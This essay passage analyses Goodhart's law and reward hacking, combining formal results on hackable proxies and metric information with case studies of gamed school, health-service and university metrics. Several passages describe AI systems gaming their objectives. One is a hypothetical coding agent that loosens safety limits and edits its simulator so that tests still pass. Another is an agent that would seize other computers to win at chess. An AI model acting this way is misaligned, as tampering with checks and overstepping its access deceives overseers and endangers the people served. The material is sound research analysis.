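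A different penalty makes correlation more useful. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the chi-squared divergence, which adds up (*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*))²/*Q*(*x*), so it heavily penalizes a policy for making very rare outputs more common. In the example above, the divergence grows as the trick gets more extreme, from about 100,000 when *t* is 1,000 to about 100 million when *t* is a million.

This penalty works because a change of policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the original policy times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. If the proxy has standard deviation σ and correlation *r* with the true reward under the original policy, the part of it that the true reward doesn't explain has standard deviation σ√(1 − *r*²). Any gain in the proxy beyond

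σ√(1 − *r*²) × √(*chi-squared divergence*)

must therefore come with a gain in the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this approach, gives σ√(1 − *r*²) as the strength of the penalty. With σ = 1, it is 0.89 for a correlation of 0.45 but only 0.31 for a correlation of 0.95, so a closer correlation allows the optimizer to move further from its starting point. The guarantee holds for heavy-tailed errors too, provided that their variance is finite, but it depends on knowing the correlation. A designer who measured metric A on 100 plans that the bug had missed would set *r* to 1 and the penalty to zero.

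## Can any metric survive unlimited optimization?

A penalty for unusual behaviour helps because it stops the optimizer from searching everywhere. It is common to think that, without some such limit, every metric fails in the end, however thick it is. People rarely spell out why, but the argument seems to need five premises:

1. Someone fixes the metric before the optimizer starts.
2. The goal depends on more than the metric records.
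3. Some reachable situation scores well without serving the goal.
4. Reaching that situation is cheaper than earning the same score honestly.
5. The optimizer searches widely enough to find it.

If all five premises are true, the optimizer games the metric. A thicker metric prevents this only if it makes one of them false. The premises are often true together, but each is false in some cases.

### Where the premises fail

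People can change a metric after the optimizer has started, but this doesn't always help. In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), the AI researcher John Wentworth retells a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they switched to rewarding total weight, it made nails like lumps of steel.

Changing the metric works better when someone keeps watching the results. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) suggests three ways to keep updating an AI system's objective. The designer can correct the system as she watches it act, the system can ask her about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can look for evidence of her wishes in its surroundings. The paper leaves open whether this would prevent a catastrophe. It notes that a designer can usually patch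 any one failure once she knows about it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

A metric that defines success, such as the result of a chess game, leaves out no part of the goal. A metric that does leave something out may still give the optimizer no way to cheat. For example, a school judged on reading scores can't raise them by cutting music lessons if the cut frees no resources for reading.

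A metric can also be slightly wrong everywhere without being badly wrong anywhere. Suppose that the metric *M* and the true value *U* never differ by more than ε in any reachable situation. The optimizer chooses *x*, which has the highest *M*, while the best choice would have been *y*. Then

*U(x)* ≥ *M(x)* − ε ≥ *M(y)* − ε ≥ *U(y)* − 2ε

If a score out of 100 is always within 2 points of the true value, the option with the highest score is at most 4 points worse than the best one available. Wentworth makes this argument in the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?* and concludes that Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation. A high correlation between the score and the true value doesn't provide this guarantee, as the lesson-plan software with the rare bug showed. The error must be limited in every reachable situation, including those nobody has seen yet, and a designer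 can rarely establish that.

Honest work is sometimes the easiest way to score well. A pupil who could cheat in a French conversation exam only by memorizing thousands of answers might find it easier to learn French. But extra effort deters only an optimizer that cares about avoiding it. If the optimizer has unlimited resources, its choice depends on whether cheating or honest work can achieve the higher score. On an exam with a maximum mark, the two may tie, and the mark then gives the optimizer no reason to prefer either.

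Real optimizers also miss high-scoring situations, but relying on this is risky. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from the oscillators of nearby computers instead of building its own oscillator. If "unlimited optimization" means that the optimizer always finds the highest-scoring situation it can reach, the argument depends on the other four premises.

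### Hackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues study whether a metric can be free of disagreements with the goal altogether. Their work is about policies, which are rules for choosing actions and may involve chance. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, *p* and *q*, for which

*proxy(p)* < *proxy(q)* and *true(p)* > *true(q)*

Switching from *p* to *q* then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Both values are expected totals, so a policy that involves chance gets the average of its possible results. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy never lowers the true reward. Ties don't count as reversals, so a proxy can give equal values to some policies whose true rewards differ and still be unhackable.

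In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot has to choose a definite set of rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer to have those two rooms clean.

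The same thing can happen with weights. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the owner can safely count clean rooms. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone, even though those two rooms are worth only 2.5 together. So whether a simple count is safe depends on values the owner may know only roughly.

Allowing the optimizer to mix its choices removes most of the safe cases. Suppose there are three options, *a*, *b* and *c*:

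| Choice | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 3 | 1 |
| *b* | 2 | 1 |
| *c* | 1 | 0 |
| *a* three times in four, otherwise *c* | 2.5 | 0.75 |

Among the three pure options, the proxy ignores the difference between *a* and *b* but never ranks a worse option above a better one. The mixture has a higher true value than *b* but a lower proxy value, so including it makes the proxy and the true value a hackable pair. The mixture doesn't have to be random. If the value of a school week is the sum of its days, a school gets the same averages by using method *a* on three days in four and method *c* on the fourth.

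Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The proof is short for policies that can toss a coin at the start and stick with the result. If the proxy is unhackable, one policy is best on both rewards and another is worst on both. In a lottery between these two, both rewards rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum as the chance of the best policy rises from 0 to 1.

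Any other policy has the same true reward as one of these lotteries and the same proxy reward as one of them. If those two lotteries differ, a lottery halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, which is a reversal. To rule out reversals, the two lotteries must be the same for every policy, so the two rewards must give the same ranking. In the table, *b* has the same true reward as an even chance of *a* or *c*, and the same proxy reward as *a* for certain. The lottery halfway between those two gives a three-in-four chance of *a* and is the mixture in the last row.

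Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't rule out reversals. Choosing *a* 95% of the time and *c* otherwise gives a proxy of 0.95 and a true value of 2.9, which is still a reversal relative to *b*. The theorem also covers nearly deterministic policies.

The impossibility result doesn't apply to a finite list of policies. As long as at least two policies on the list lead to different behaviour, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a perfect copy of the true ranking. Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually changing the true reward until two policies are tied and about to swap places. The reward at that point is unhackable because a tie doesn't reverse the true ranking. A designer who can limit the optimizer to a finite list can therefore have a simple metric that never misleads. But the theorem guarantees only that such a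 metric exists, so the one she has chosen may still mislead.

A hackable metric isn't necessarily disastrous. An optimizer that maximizes the proxy in the table picks *a*, *b* or some mixture of them, so it gets a true value of at least 2 out of a possible 3. If the table also had an option with a proxy of 2 and a true value of −100, the optimizer would pick that one, and the result would be terrible. Both proxies are hackable, and the definition doesn't distinguish between them, or between a thick metric that ranks one pair of policies wrongly and a thin one that ranks half the pairs wrongly.

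Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts behaviour that does a great deal of good but scores badly on the proxy, and an optimizer trying to raise the proxy is unlikely to find such behaviour. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They suggest that later definitions could ignore small losses, or weight each reversal by how likely the optimizer is to encounter it.

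### How many bits a safe metric needs

Under the theorem on hackability, a metric is either perfect or hackable. Marklund and colleagues instead ask how much detail a metric needs to be safe. In their model, a designer writes a proxy reward, and an agent that understands its environment perfectly then maximizes it. Both the proxy and the true reward depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. The proxy's detail is its mutual information with the true reward, measured in bits, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

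If a designer answers a thousand yes-or-no questions about her preferences, a reward model built only from those answers has at most 1,000 bits of mutual information with her preferences, even if the model's file fills a hard disk.

The result compares two agents. One follows a policy that somebody chose without any information about the environment or the goal. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other agent is very capable and maximizes a reward that was also chosen without any information. It might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary formula, which Marklund and colleagues expect to be much worse. They place a safety threshold between the two outcomes and call any average result below it catastrophic.

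If the average result is at or above the threshold, they prove that

*bits* ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*

*D* = *t* log₂(*t*/*q*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *q*))

Here *t* is the safety threshold. The baseline *q* is the average true reward from maximizing the best reward chosen without information, plus half its standard deviation. For each outcome, we average over possible environments the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and *p* is the highest of these averages.

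*D* is roughly the number of bits needed to specify one safe outcome. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, it is about 2.33 bits. It grows slowly as the baseline falls, reaching only about 9 bits at a baseline of one in a million.

The other factor, 1/*p*, is needed because a safe outcome is useless if the agent can't bring it about. The designer therefore needs a list of alternatives. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent has to go through about a million of them to find one that is. Multiplying the two factors gives about 2.3 million bits, or a little under 300 kilobytes. That is about the size of a short novel in plain text, which a determined designer could manage.

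Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they expect far larger numbers in practice. In their example, a coding agent runs software for an electricity company, and an outcome is the complete record of what the agent will observe, including all requests, incoming data and logs. They suggest that specifying one such record might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to list millions or billions of them.

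But the terabytes are needed to pick out one particular record. By their own formula, the number of bits needed to pick out a safe record depends on how rare safe records are. If one in a million is safe, it takes about 20 bits. It would take a terabyte only if about one record in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were safe. Safe records may be that rare, since nearly every random string of data is noise that no working power grid would produce. But a designer could rule out most of the noise with one sentence requiring the logs to be readable.

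Their theorem doesn't allow for such sentences, because it assumes that the true reward of each outcome is independent of the others. Under that assumption, knowing that one record is safe reveals nothing about a copy that differs by a single character, so the designer can't state a rule and can only list outcomes one by one.

Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes come in independent groups and all the outcomes in a group are equally good. The formula stays the same, except that *p* is now the chance of reaching a group instead of a single outcome. They argue that this hardly changes the result, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. In the extreme case, the agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none, so *p* is still one in a million.

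That seems wrong for many of the details in a record. Suppose a complete record includes the temperature in every town at every hour. The agent can bring about a particular record only if the weather happens to match it, which is very unlikely. The group of records in which the lights stay on includes some for almost any weather, so the agent is much more likely to be able to bring about one of those.

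Suppose each group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent then has a 63% chance of being able to reach at least one outcome in a given group, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to less than 4. Four bits may still be far too few, since the formula gives only a lower limit, but in this case the theorem no longer shows that a safe metric is infeasible.

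So the result depends mostly on whether the things people value have patterns that a designer can state. If McDowell is right that cruel acts have nothing in common in descriptive terms, a metric built from descriptions may need close to one entry per outcome. If people mostly want things like working power grids, a fairly short description could cover an enormous number of outcomes, but it would still have to cover the ones that a very capable agent would choose.

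Marklund and colleagues give an example in which adding a second metric doesn't prevent gaming. They imagine rewarding a coding agent for reducing outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. The tests were meant to catch changes like the looser limits, but the agent could change the simulator just as easily.

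### What a weaker optimizer can do with a thin metric

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a proxy with very little information can help if the agent doesn't optimize it too hard. They call this "Goldilocks' law". The agent starts from an even mixture of the best policies that somebody could choose with no information. It then maximizes

λ × (*expected proxy reward*) − (*KL divergence from the starting mixture*)

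where λ represents optimization pressure. For any number of bits above zero, however small, there is a proxy with no more information than that and a value of λ at which the agent does better on average than its starting mixture. The theorem requires only that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others, since otherwise there would be nothing to gain.

Suppose there are two starting policies, one worth 0.6 and the other 0.4, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing at random gives 0.5 on average. A hint that is right 60% of the time contains only about 0.03 bits, but following it raises the average to 0.52. Following the hint completely is safe here because there are only two policies and both are tolerable. With billions of policies, the proxy could easily be badly overrating the policy it scores highest.

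The theorem doesn't give the right λ or the size of the gain. The penalty is also infinite for any policy outside the starting mixture, so unless the mixture includes every policy, the agent can choose only among policies that already looked as good as any to someone who knew nothing. The theorem is some comfort to people who use thin metrics with limited optimizers, but it doesn't help with unlimited ones.

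### True names

Wentworth thinks people sometimes find a mathematical definition of a concept that keeps working under a great deal of optimization pressure, which he calls a "true name". He rejects the common intuition that everything is an imperfect proxy and will eventually fail. He originally described a true name as sufficiently "precise", but changed the word to "robust" after a commenter objected that precision wasn't the important property.

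His main example is secure electronic equipment that might leak secrets by radio. The engineers could ensure that the radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, but a clever adversary might still recover the secrets from more complicated statistics. For example, suppose an internal signal is −1, 0 or 1, each equally often, and the radio signal is its square. The correlation is zero, but an adversary who reads 0 knows that the internal signal is 0, and one who reads 1 knows that it is either −1 or 1.

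If the engineers achieve zero mutual information instead, the radio signal is statistically independent of the internal one. Hearing the radio signal doesn't change the odds of any internal signal, so no amount of cleverness or computing power will help the adversary. One way to achieve this is the one-time pad, which Wentworth also mentions. To send a secret bit, the device tosses a fair coin, then sends the bit unchanged on heads and reversed on tails. Whether the secret is 0 or 1, an eavesdropper is equally likely to hear 0 or 1. The intended recipient has a copy of the coin tosses and can undo the reversals.

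This closes the gap between "this signal reveals nothing" and the quantity that the engineers check, but the gap can reappear in the formal statement if they check too few signals. Suppose the radio sends the disguised bit, while the device's power consumption depends on the coin. Neither signal alone has any mutual information with the secret, but an adversary who observes both can work out the secret. The engineers therefore have to consider all the signals the adversary can observe together.

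The gap can also reappear in measurement. A commenter on *Why Agent Foundations?* argued that nobody can confirm that mutual information is zero, because this would take an infinite sample. If we toss two independent fair coins three times each and both land heads, heads, tails, the sample suggests a strong relationship that doesn't exist. The commenter added that gravity makes any two things correlate slightly, so the true figure is never exactly zero. In this view, escaping Goodhart's law by achieving zero mutual information is like solving an impossible computing problem by assuming a machine that solves it.

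One reply pointed out that programmers routinely write software that avoids infinite loops, although no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. Engineers can likewise design a system to leak almost nothing, even if nobody can measure the leak of an arbitrary system. The original commenter answered that programmers can read their own code, whereas people know physical systems only from finite observations. Another commenter replied that engineers do know how their hardware works. They can put a thick lead wall around it and treat "zero" as zero within some tolerance, as long as they aren't facing an intelligent and resourceful adversary.

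That condition is a large concession in an argument about unlimited optimization. How much it matters depends on how the harm adds up. Suppose an adversary wants a random 128-bit key, and each transmission leaks at most 0.001 bits about it beyond what earlier transmissions have revealed. Recovering the key with certainty then takes at least 128,000 transmissions. If the owners change the key every thousand transmissions, they lose at most 1 bit of each key, a limit that disappears if they never change it. A small error can therefore be acceptable if somebody limits how long the optimizer can exploit it.

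The owners want the equipment sealed to protect their secrets, but even a perfect seal may not do that, because an adversary who can't use the radio can bribe an employee.

### How to recognize a true name

In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth compares the search for these definitions to early physics. Newton had to work out force, mass and acceleration together, and the simple relationship between them, F = ma, was a sign that he had the right concepts. This is much like Cronbach and Meehl's web of predictions, but with exact laws instead of correlations.

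A wrong definition tends to exclude some cases that belong and include others that don't. For example, a system is modular, roughly, if it has parts that interact mostly within themselves. Wentworth thinks the usual ways of measuring this leave out some modular systems and count others that aren't modular in an important sense. Theorems about a wrong definition also tend to need a lot of assumptions and prove little.

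Proof alone can't show that a definition fits the concept. Wentworth describes theorems that seem to show that if nobody can extract free money from a system, it must act as if it were maximizing a single utility function. Ideal financial markets are a counterexample. The trades a market accepts depend on which traders have become rich, and therefore on the path of earlier trading. The theorems tacitly assumed that preferences don't depend on the path.

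Mutual information is a favourable case because secrecy was already close to a mathematical idea. Nobody has a comparable definition of reading ability or kindness, and Wentworth refers to the true name of human values only "insofar as such a thing exists". He also says that finding true names is a rare skill.

He suggests that a designer might not need to write the definition down if she can set up a process that finds it. In his view, competitive markets and makers' reputations mostly solved the problem of getting useful nails. A carpenter who buys bad nails finds out when he uses them, then buys from someone else, so nobody needs a formula for nail quality. The users' many judgements replace a fixed metric. This works less well if there is only one seller, or if a defect takes twenty years to appear.

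### When the metric is the goal

For some metrics, scoring well is the goal itself rather than a proxy for it. In chess, a player who delivers checkmate under the rules has won, so she can search for checkmate as hard as she likes without opening a gap between the metric and the goal.

Many game scores aren't like this. Skalse and colleagues mention an AI system in a boat-racing game that went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. Its score counted the items, but the people who set it up wanted it to race. A chess program would have a similar fault if its designers rewarded it for each piece it captured.

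Even when the rules define success correctly, something has to record the result, and a player with access to the computer that runs a tournament could change the stored result without winning. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running task in which an agent learned to turn cartwheels and exceeded earlier performance by so much that it broke the simulator. The simulator was supposed to represent physics, but the agent could score by any movement the program allowed.

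Machine-checked proofs are similar. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. If it works correctly and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, whether a mathematician wrote the proof or a program found it after trying a billion variations. If the goal is to prove that exact statement, there is no gap between the measure and the goal.

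The statement may still differ from the question someone meant to ask. Suppose a mathematician wants a program to settle Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³. She forgets to write "positive". The program refutes her statement with 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the proof assistant correctly accepts the refutation, although it doesn't settle the claim she meant. A more powerful search wouldn't help, because a search for the easiest answer finds this sort of mistake.

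The proof assistant can also have a bug, or accept an extra axiom that makes the result trivial. These risks are smaller than those of most metrics, because people can keep the core of the checker short and run the same proof through a second checker. But they still matter if the optimizer can modify the checker, as the coding agent modifies its simulator.

The mathematician may also have wanted the proof in order to understand why the theorem is true, and a correct proof of a million lines may not help her do that. A company may want a proof that its software is safe, but the proof covers only the behaviour that the formal statement describes. In both cases the metric is sound, but people have started using it as a proxy for something else.

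Skalse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI systems with narrow tasks. A reward for winning at chess may define winning perfectly, but it is also a proxy for everything else the system's owner cares about, and that proxy is hackable if every policy is available. A program that can only choose legal moves has few ways to do harm, mainly because its options are so limited. If it could also take over other people's computers to search for better moves, the reward would favor doing so, and its record of wins would still be accurate.

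## What happened when institutions used richer metrics?

Few institutions have a metric that determines success as conclusively as checkmate does in chess. Some have made their metrics thicker, by testing harder skills or counting many more things, and then tied money or jobs to the results.

When scores rise in a scheme like this, people may have improved at the work. They may also have taken effort away from work that nobody records, as the theory of divided effort predicts, or reported false figures. All three can happen at once. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, point out that a central office can't tell which of these happened if it sees only that a target has been met. It needs a second source of information, such as another test of the same children, records of care that earns no payment, or patients' accounts of how long they waited.

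### Kentucky's written tests

In the early 1990s, Kentucky began judging its schools by the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). Pupils wrote out answers and collected their work in portfolios, so that teachers who taught to the test would be teaching something worthwhile instead of drilling a format. Schools could earn reward money for gains. According to FairTest's *Kentucky's Assessment Program*, the state could also take over schools whose scores fell or kept failing to rise. A critical account from the Hoover Institution cites an estimate that the system cost $120 million to $254 million in the 1995–96 school year.

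*Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, December 1997) reported that Kentucky's scores rose in every content area in elementary, middle and high schools, with the largest gains in reading and mathematics.

Kentucky's pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of children in each state. No school gains or loses by its NAEP results, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for the test. If children in Kentucky were reading much better, their NAEP scores should have risen too. In the 1998 RAND study *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared gains on the two tests to determine how much of the KIRIS gains was real learning and how much was inflation, meaning a rise in scores beyond any rise in what pupils know.

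In fourth-grade reading, KIRIS scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years, enough to move an average pupil above roughly 77% of the pupils tested two years earlier. Kentucky's NAEP reading scores hardly changed over the same period. In mathematics, KIRIS gains were about four times as large as NAEP gains. Koretz and Barron concluded that the KIRIS gains were substantially inflated. Ten years later, in Education Week (2008), Koretz still counted KIRIS among the most serious examples of score inflation in the research literature.

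Some of the difference could have an innocent explanation. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*, on a similar dispute about Texas, argues that scores should rise faster on a test that follows the state's curriculum than on a more generic test. If Kentucky's schools taught more of the material that was on KIRIS but not on NAEP, their pupils could have learned a lot that NAEP didn't measure.

*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) uses state and NAEP results from 2009 to 2024 to estimate that state tests overstate NAEP trends by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. It also cites an earlier study of four states in the 1990s that put the figure at 0.08. Kentucky's discrepancy in fourth-grade reading was about nine times that. This was one subject in one grade, in the early years of a new test, when theories of score inflation predict the largest discrepancies. Still, it seems too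 large for curriculum alone to explain.

Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed Kentucky's teachers for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. The teachers reported making broad changes to their teaching as well as preparing pupils for the test. But they credited the first gains in their schools much more to preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

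Koretz's 2008 article explains how this can happen on a well-designed test. Even if every question is worth asking, teachers who can predict the test may neglect whatever it leaves out. If the writing task is a letter to a newspaper three years in a row, a class can spend the spring on letters and never write a story. Koretz adds that matching a test more closely to a published curriculum can make this worse if people take it too far. Written answers made KIRIS a thicker metric without making it harder to predict.

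Some improvement was probably real. Kentucky's fourth graders scored higher on NAEP reading in 1998 than in 1994, but people doubted the gain because of how many children with disabilities were left out of the 1998 test. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) describes a researcher who compared the excluded children with similar pupils who had taken the state's own reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. This doesn't show that KIRIS caused the gain, since the state had reformed its schools in other ways at the same time. Comparing the two tests also can't show whether schools cut back on things that neither test covers, such as music.

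The best-documented false figures in Kentucky came from a computer error that, according to FairTest, gave some schools lower scores than they had earned. When the state corrected the error, more schools qualified for rewards, and Kentucky ended its contract with the company that had helped develop the test. In January 1998, Education Week (1998) obtained a draft review of KIRIS whose authors wrote that they would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" based on its results unless KIRIS was changed.

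### Paying family doctors on 146 indicators

The British government tried to make a metric thicker by making it very broad. In 2004 it introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), which tied up to 25% of family doctors' income to 146 indicators. Of these, 76 were clinical, such as whether patients with diabetes had a recent blood pressure reading, and 70 covered the organisation of the practice and patients' experience. The wide range was partly meant to stop doctors from concentrating on a few activities. For most indicators, a practice began to earn points once it met the target for more than 40% of its patients and stopped earning more at an upper threshold.

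Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, investigated whether doctors neglected work that QOF didn't reward. They tracked 23 rewarded activities and 19 unrewarded ones in the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. They used data from 2000–1 to 2002–3 to project each activity's trend, then compared the projection with what practices did.

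In the first year of payments, practices beat the projection on 22 of the 23 rewarded activities. By the third year they were still ahead on 14 but had fallen behind on six. On the unrewarded activities as a whole, practices matched the projection in the first year and were below it by the third. Unrewarded measurements, such as certain blood tests, were 5.6 percentage points below it. Unrewarded prescribing was also below the projection overall, though the results varied a lot between activities.

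Care can improve and still fall below a projection. In 2000–1, about 16% of patients with peripheral arterial disease (narrowed arteries, usually in the legs) had a recent cholesterol result on file. By 2006–7, 54% did, but the earlier trend predicted 64%. Practices recorded the weight of patients with osteoarthritis, which was also unrewarded, more often than the trend predicted.

These results depend on how long the early trends would have lasted. The share of heart patients with a blood sugar result on file rose from 27.5% to 52.6% in the two years to 2002–3. Projecting that trend forward gives 95.5% by 2006–7, so practices that reached 86% count as having fallen behind. They may have neglected the test, or the patients still untested may have been the hardest to reach. Doran and colleagues used a statistical scale that reduces this problem, and showed that the first two years of data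 predicted the third quite well. But the scheme started in every practice at once, so there were no practices without payments to compare with.

In *A sad fact widely known*, a reply to other researchers, Doran, Reeves and colleagues (2011) give one more argument that the payments mattered. They note that doctors began giving rewarded activities a higher priority just when the payments arrived, and argue that this would be an extraordinary coincidence if the two were unrelated.

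### Better care or better records?

Some of the early improvement probably came from better record-keeping. Five of the six activities with the largest gains were recording whether a patient smoked. The share of stroke patients whose smoking status was recorded rose from 35% in 2002–3 to 86% in 2004–5. Some doctors had presumably already been asking but not writing down the answer. In interviews reviewed in *A pay for performance scheme in primary care*, practice staff attributed much of the rise in their scores to more consistent work and better recording.

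Better recording has some value, since it lets the next doctor see that a patient smokes. But some records were suspect. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of the year, and clustered at the payment target. A doctor could produce this pattern by rounding down, or by measuring again until a reading was low enough.

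Practices could also change which patients counted toward their scores. Under QOF, doctors could leave out patients for whom an indicator was inappropriate, such as those who were dying or couldn't safely take a drug. Suppose a practice has 100 patients with heart disease and treats 70 of them. Its rate is 70%, but if it excludes 13 of the untreated patients, the rate becomes 70 out of 87, or about 80%. The cure rates of the old asylums also depended heavily on the denominator.

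In 2005–6, practices excluded an average of 3% of patients from measurement indicators and 13% from treatment indicators. These averages don't show how many exclusions were gaming. Doctors had more reason to exclude patients from treatment targets, which are harder to meet, but honest exclusions would also be more common for treatment, because almost anyone can have their blood pressure taken and many people can't take a particular drug. Without exclusions, the scheme would have paid doctors to prescribe drugs to people whom the drugs might harm.

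### When the payments stopped

QOF dropped many indicators in 2014, and Scotland abandoned its QOF payments in 2016. Ho and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of what happened when payments began and ended. The table shows the median change for each group of indicators, in percentage points above or below the earlier trend.

| Group | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Payment introduced (83 indicators, 72 at three years) | +6.1 | +0.7 |
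| Never paid (19 indicators) | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Payment withdrawn (31 indicators) | −10.7 | −12.8 |

The never-paid row isn't independent confirmation of neglect, because its 19 indicators come from Doran and colleagues' study.

Practices lost more quality when payments stopped than they had gained from the payments. This was also true among similar indicators. For 14 sets of these with data on both changes, the median gain three years after payments began was 1.4 points, and the median loss three years after they ended was 3.9. Ho and colleagues suggest that the payments may have weakened doctors' own motivation to maintain standards. The loss is also easier to measure than the gain, because quality was stable before payments ended but already rising when they began, and nobody knows how long that rise would have continued without them.

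The largest losses were in more complicated work such as screening the feet of patients with diabetes. Three years after payments for seven such indicators stopped, the median was 46 points below trend. Again, some doctors may have kept providing the care but stopped recording it. Ho and colleagues suspect this for advice to women with epilepsy who might become pregnant, which practices hadn't routinely recorded before they were paid for it.

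Patients' health is a better guide to improvement because doctors can't change it just by changing what they record. By the third year of QOF, hospital admissions that good primary care can often prevent had fallen 7.7% further for the conditions it covered than for unrelated ones. Other programmes were also trying to reduce those admissions, so the whole difference can't be attributed to QOF. Deaths from the conditions it covered didn't fall faster than would be expected from a comparison with similar countries. Patients also reported slightly worse continuity of care, which roughly means seeing the same doctor each time.

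QOF's weights may have been part of the problem. Its points determined how much doctors earned for each activity, so ideally activities that saved more lives would have earned more points. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* (Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues, 2012) tested this for the 2004 and 2006 versions. It estimated each indicator's health gain in lives saved and in quality-adjusted life years, which account for both length of life and health, and found that neither was related to the size of the payment. QOF covered much of what good care depends on, but it gave doctors little guidance on which parts mattered most.

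### Waiting times in English hospitals

Waiting time is a thin measure of a hospital because it doesn't measure whether the operation was necessary or went well. In the early 2000s, the English government used annual star ratings to put heavy pressure on health service organisations to reduce waiting times. Managers with poor results risked public shaming and dismissal. Bevan and Hood call this regime "targets and terror".

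Reported waits fell quickly. In March 2003, almost no patient in England was reported as having waited more than 12 months for a planned admission. The figures for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, were 10%, 16% and 22%. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, even though more people were coming in.

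The economist Carol Propper and her colleagues later used Scotland as a comparison group to estimate the effect of the targets on planned treatment. They found that the targets reduced waits in England, with no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored care to achieve this or that patients left in worse health. Hospitals that really put more effort into treating people sooner served the goal, even though the metric was thin.

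Some of the other figures were wrong. Ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. An inspection found that a third of services had "corrected" their response times, and some records showed a suspicious spike just under eight minutes. Services also disagreed about which calls were life-threatening, putting anywhere from under 10% to over 50% in that category. National auditors found that nine hospital trusts had inappropriately altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In some cases junior staff had followed incorrect procedures, while in others the changes looked deliberate.

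Surveys of emergency patients suggest that false reporting and real improvement happened together. In 2004–5, hospitals reported seeing 96% of patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients said this had happened to them. Two years earlier, only 69% had said so. The official figures were probably too high, and patients were also waiting less. (Patients may misremember how long they waited, but probably not by more in one year than another.)

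Hospitals could meet the four-hour target without running a better department year-round. Some brought in extra staff for the weeks when waits were measured, and some cancelled operations. Others left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls.

The clearest case of harm from shifting effort toward a target was in an eye clinic. Its hospital met the target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and that is probably an underestimate. Propper and colleagues' finding is an average across hospitals, so it doesn't rule out cases like this one. Nobody knows how many such cases there were, because nobody audited hospitals systematically and most evidence of gaming came from separate inquiries.

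### Composite rankings

The star ratings were less thin than waiting times alone because each organisation's rating combined about 50 kinds of target, though a few key targets had special status. Bevan and Hood note that a hospital could have three stars, the highest rating, and still contain a "scandalously poor clinical service". A study they cite found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care.

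University rankings also combine many measures, and often rely on the universities to supply the data. In its 2022 edition, *US News* ranked Columbia University joint second among national universities in the United States. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematician at Columbia, then checked the figures it had submitted against other information about the university and found that several didn't match. Columbia had reported, for example, that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. The university later admitted to errors and published a figure of about 57%, and it ranked 18th in the next edition.

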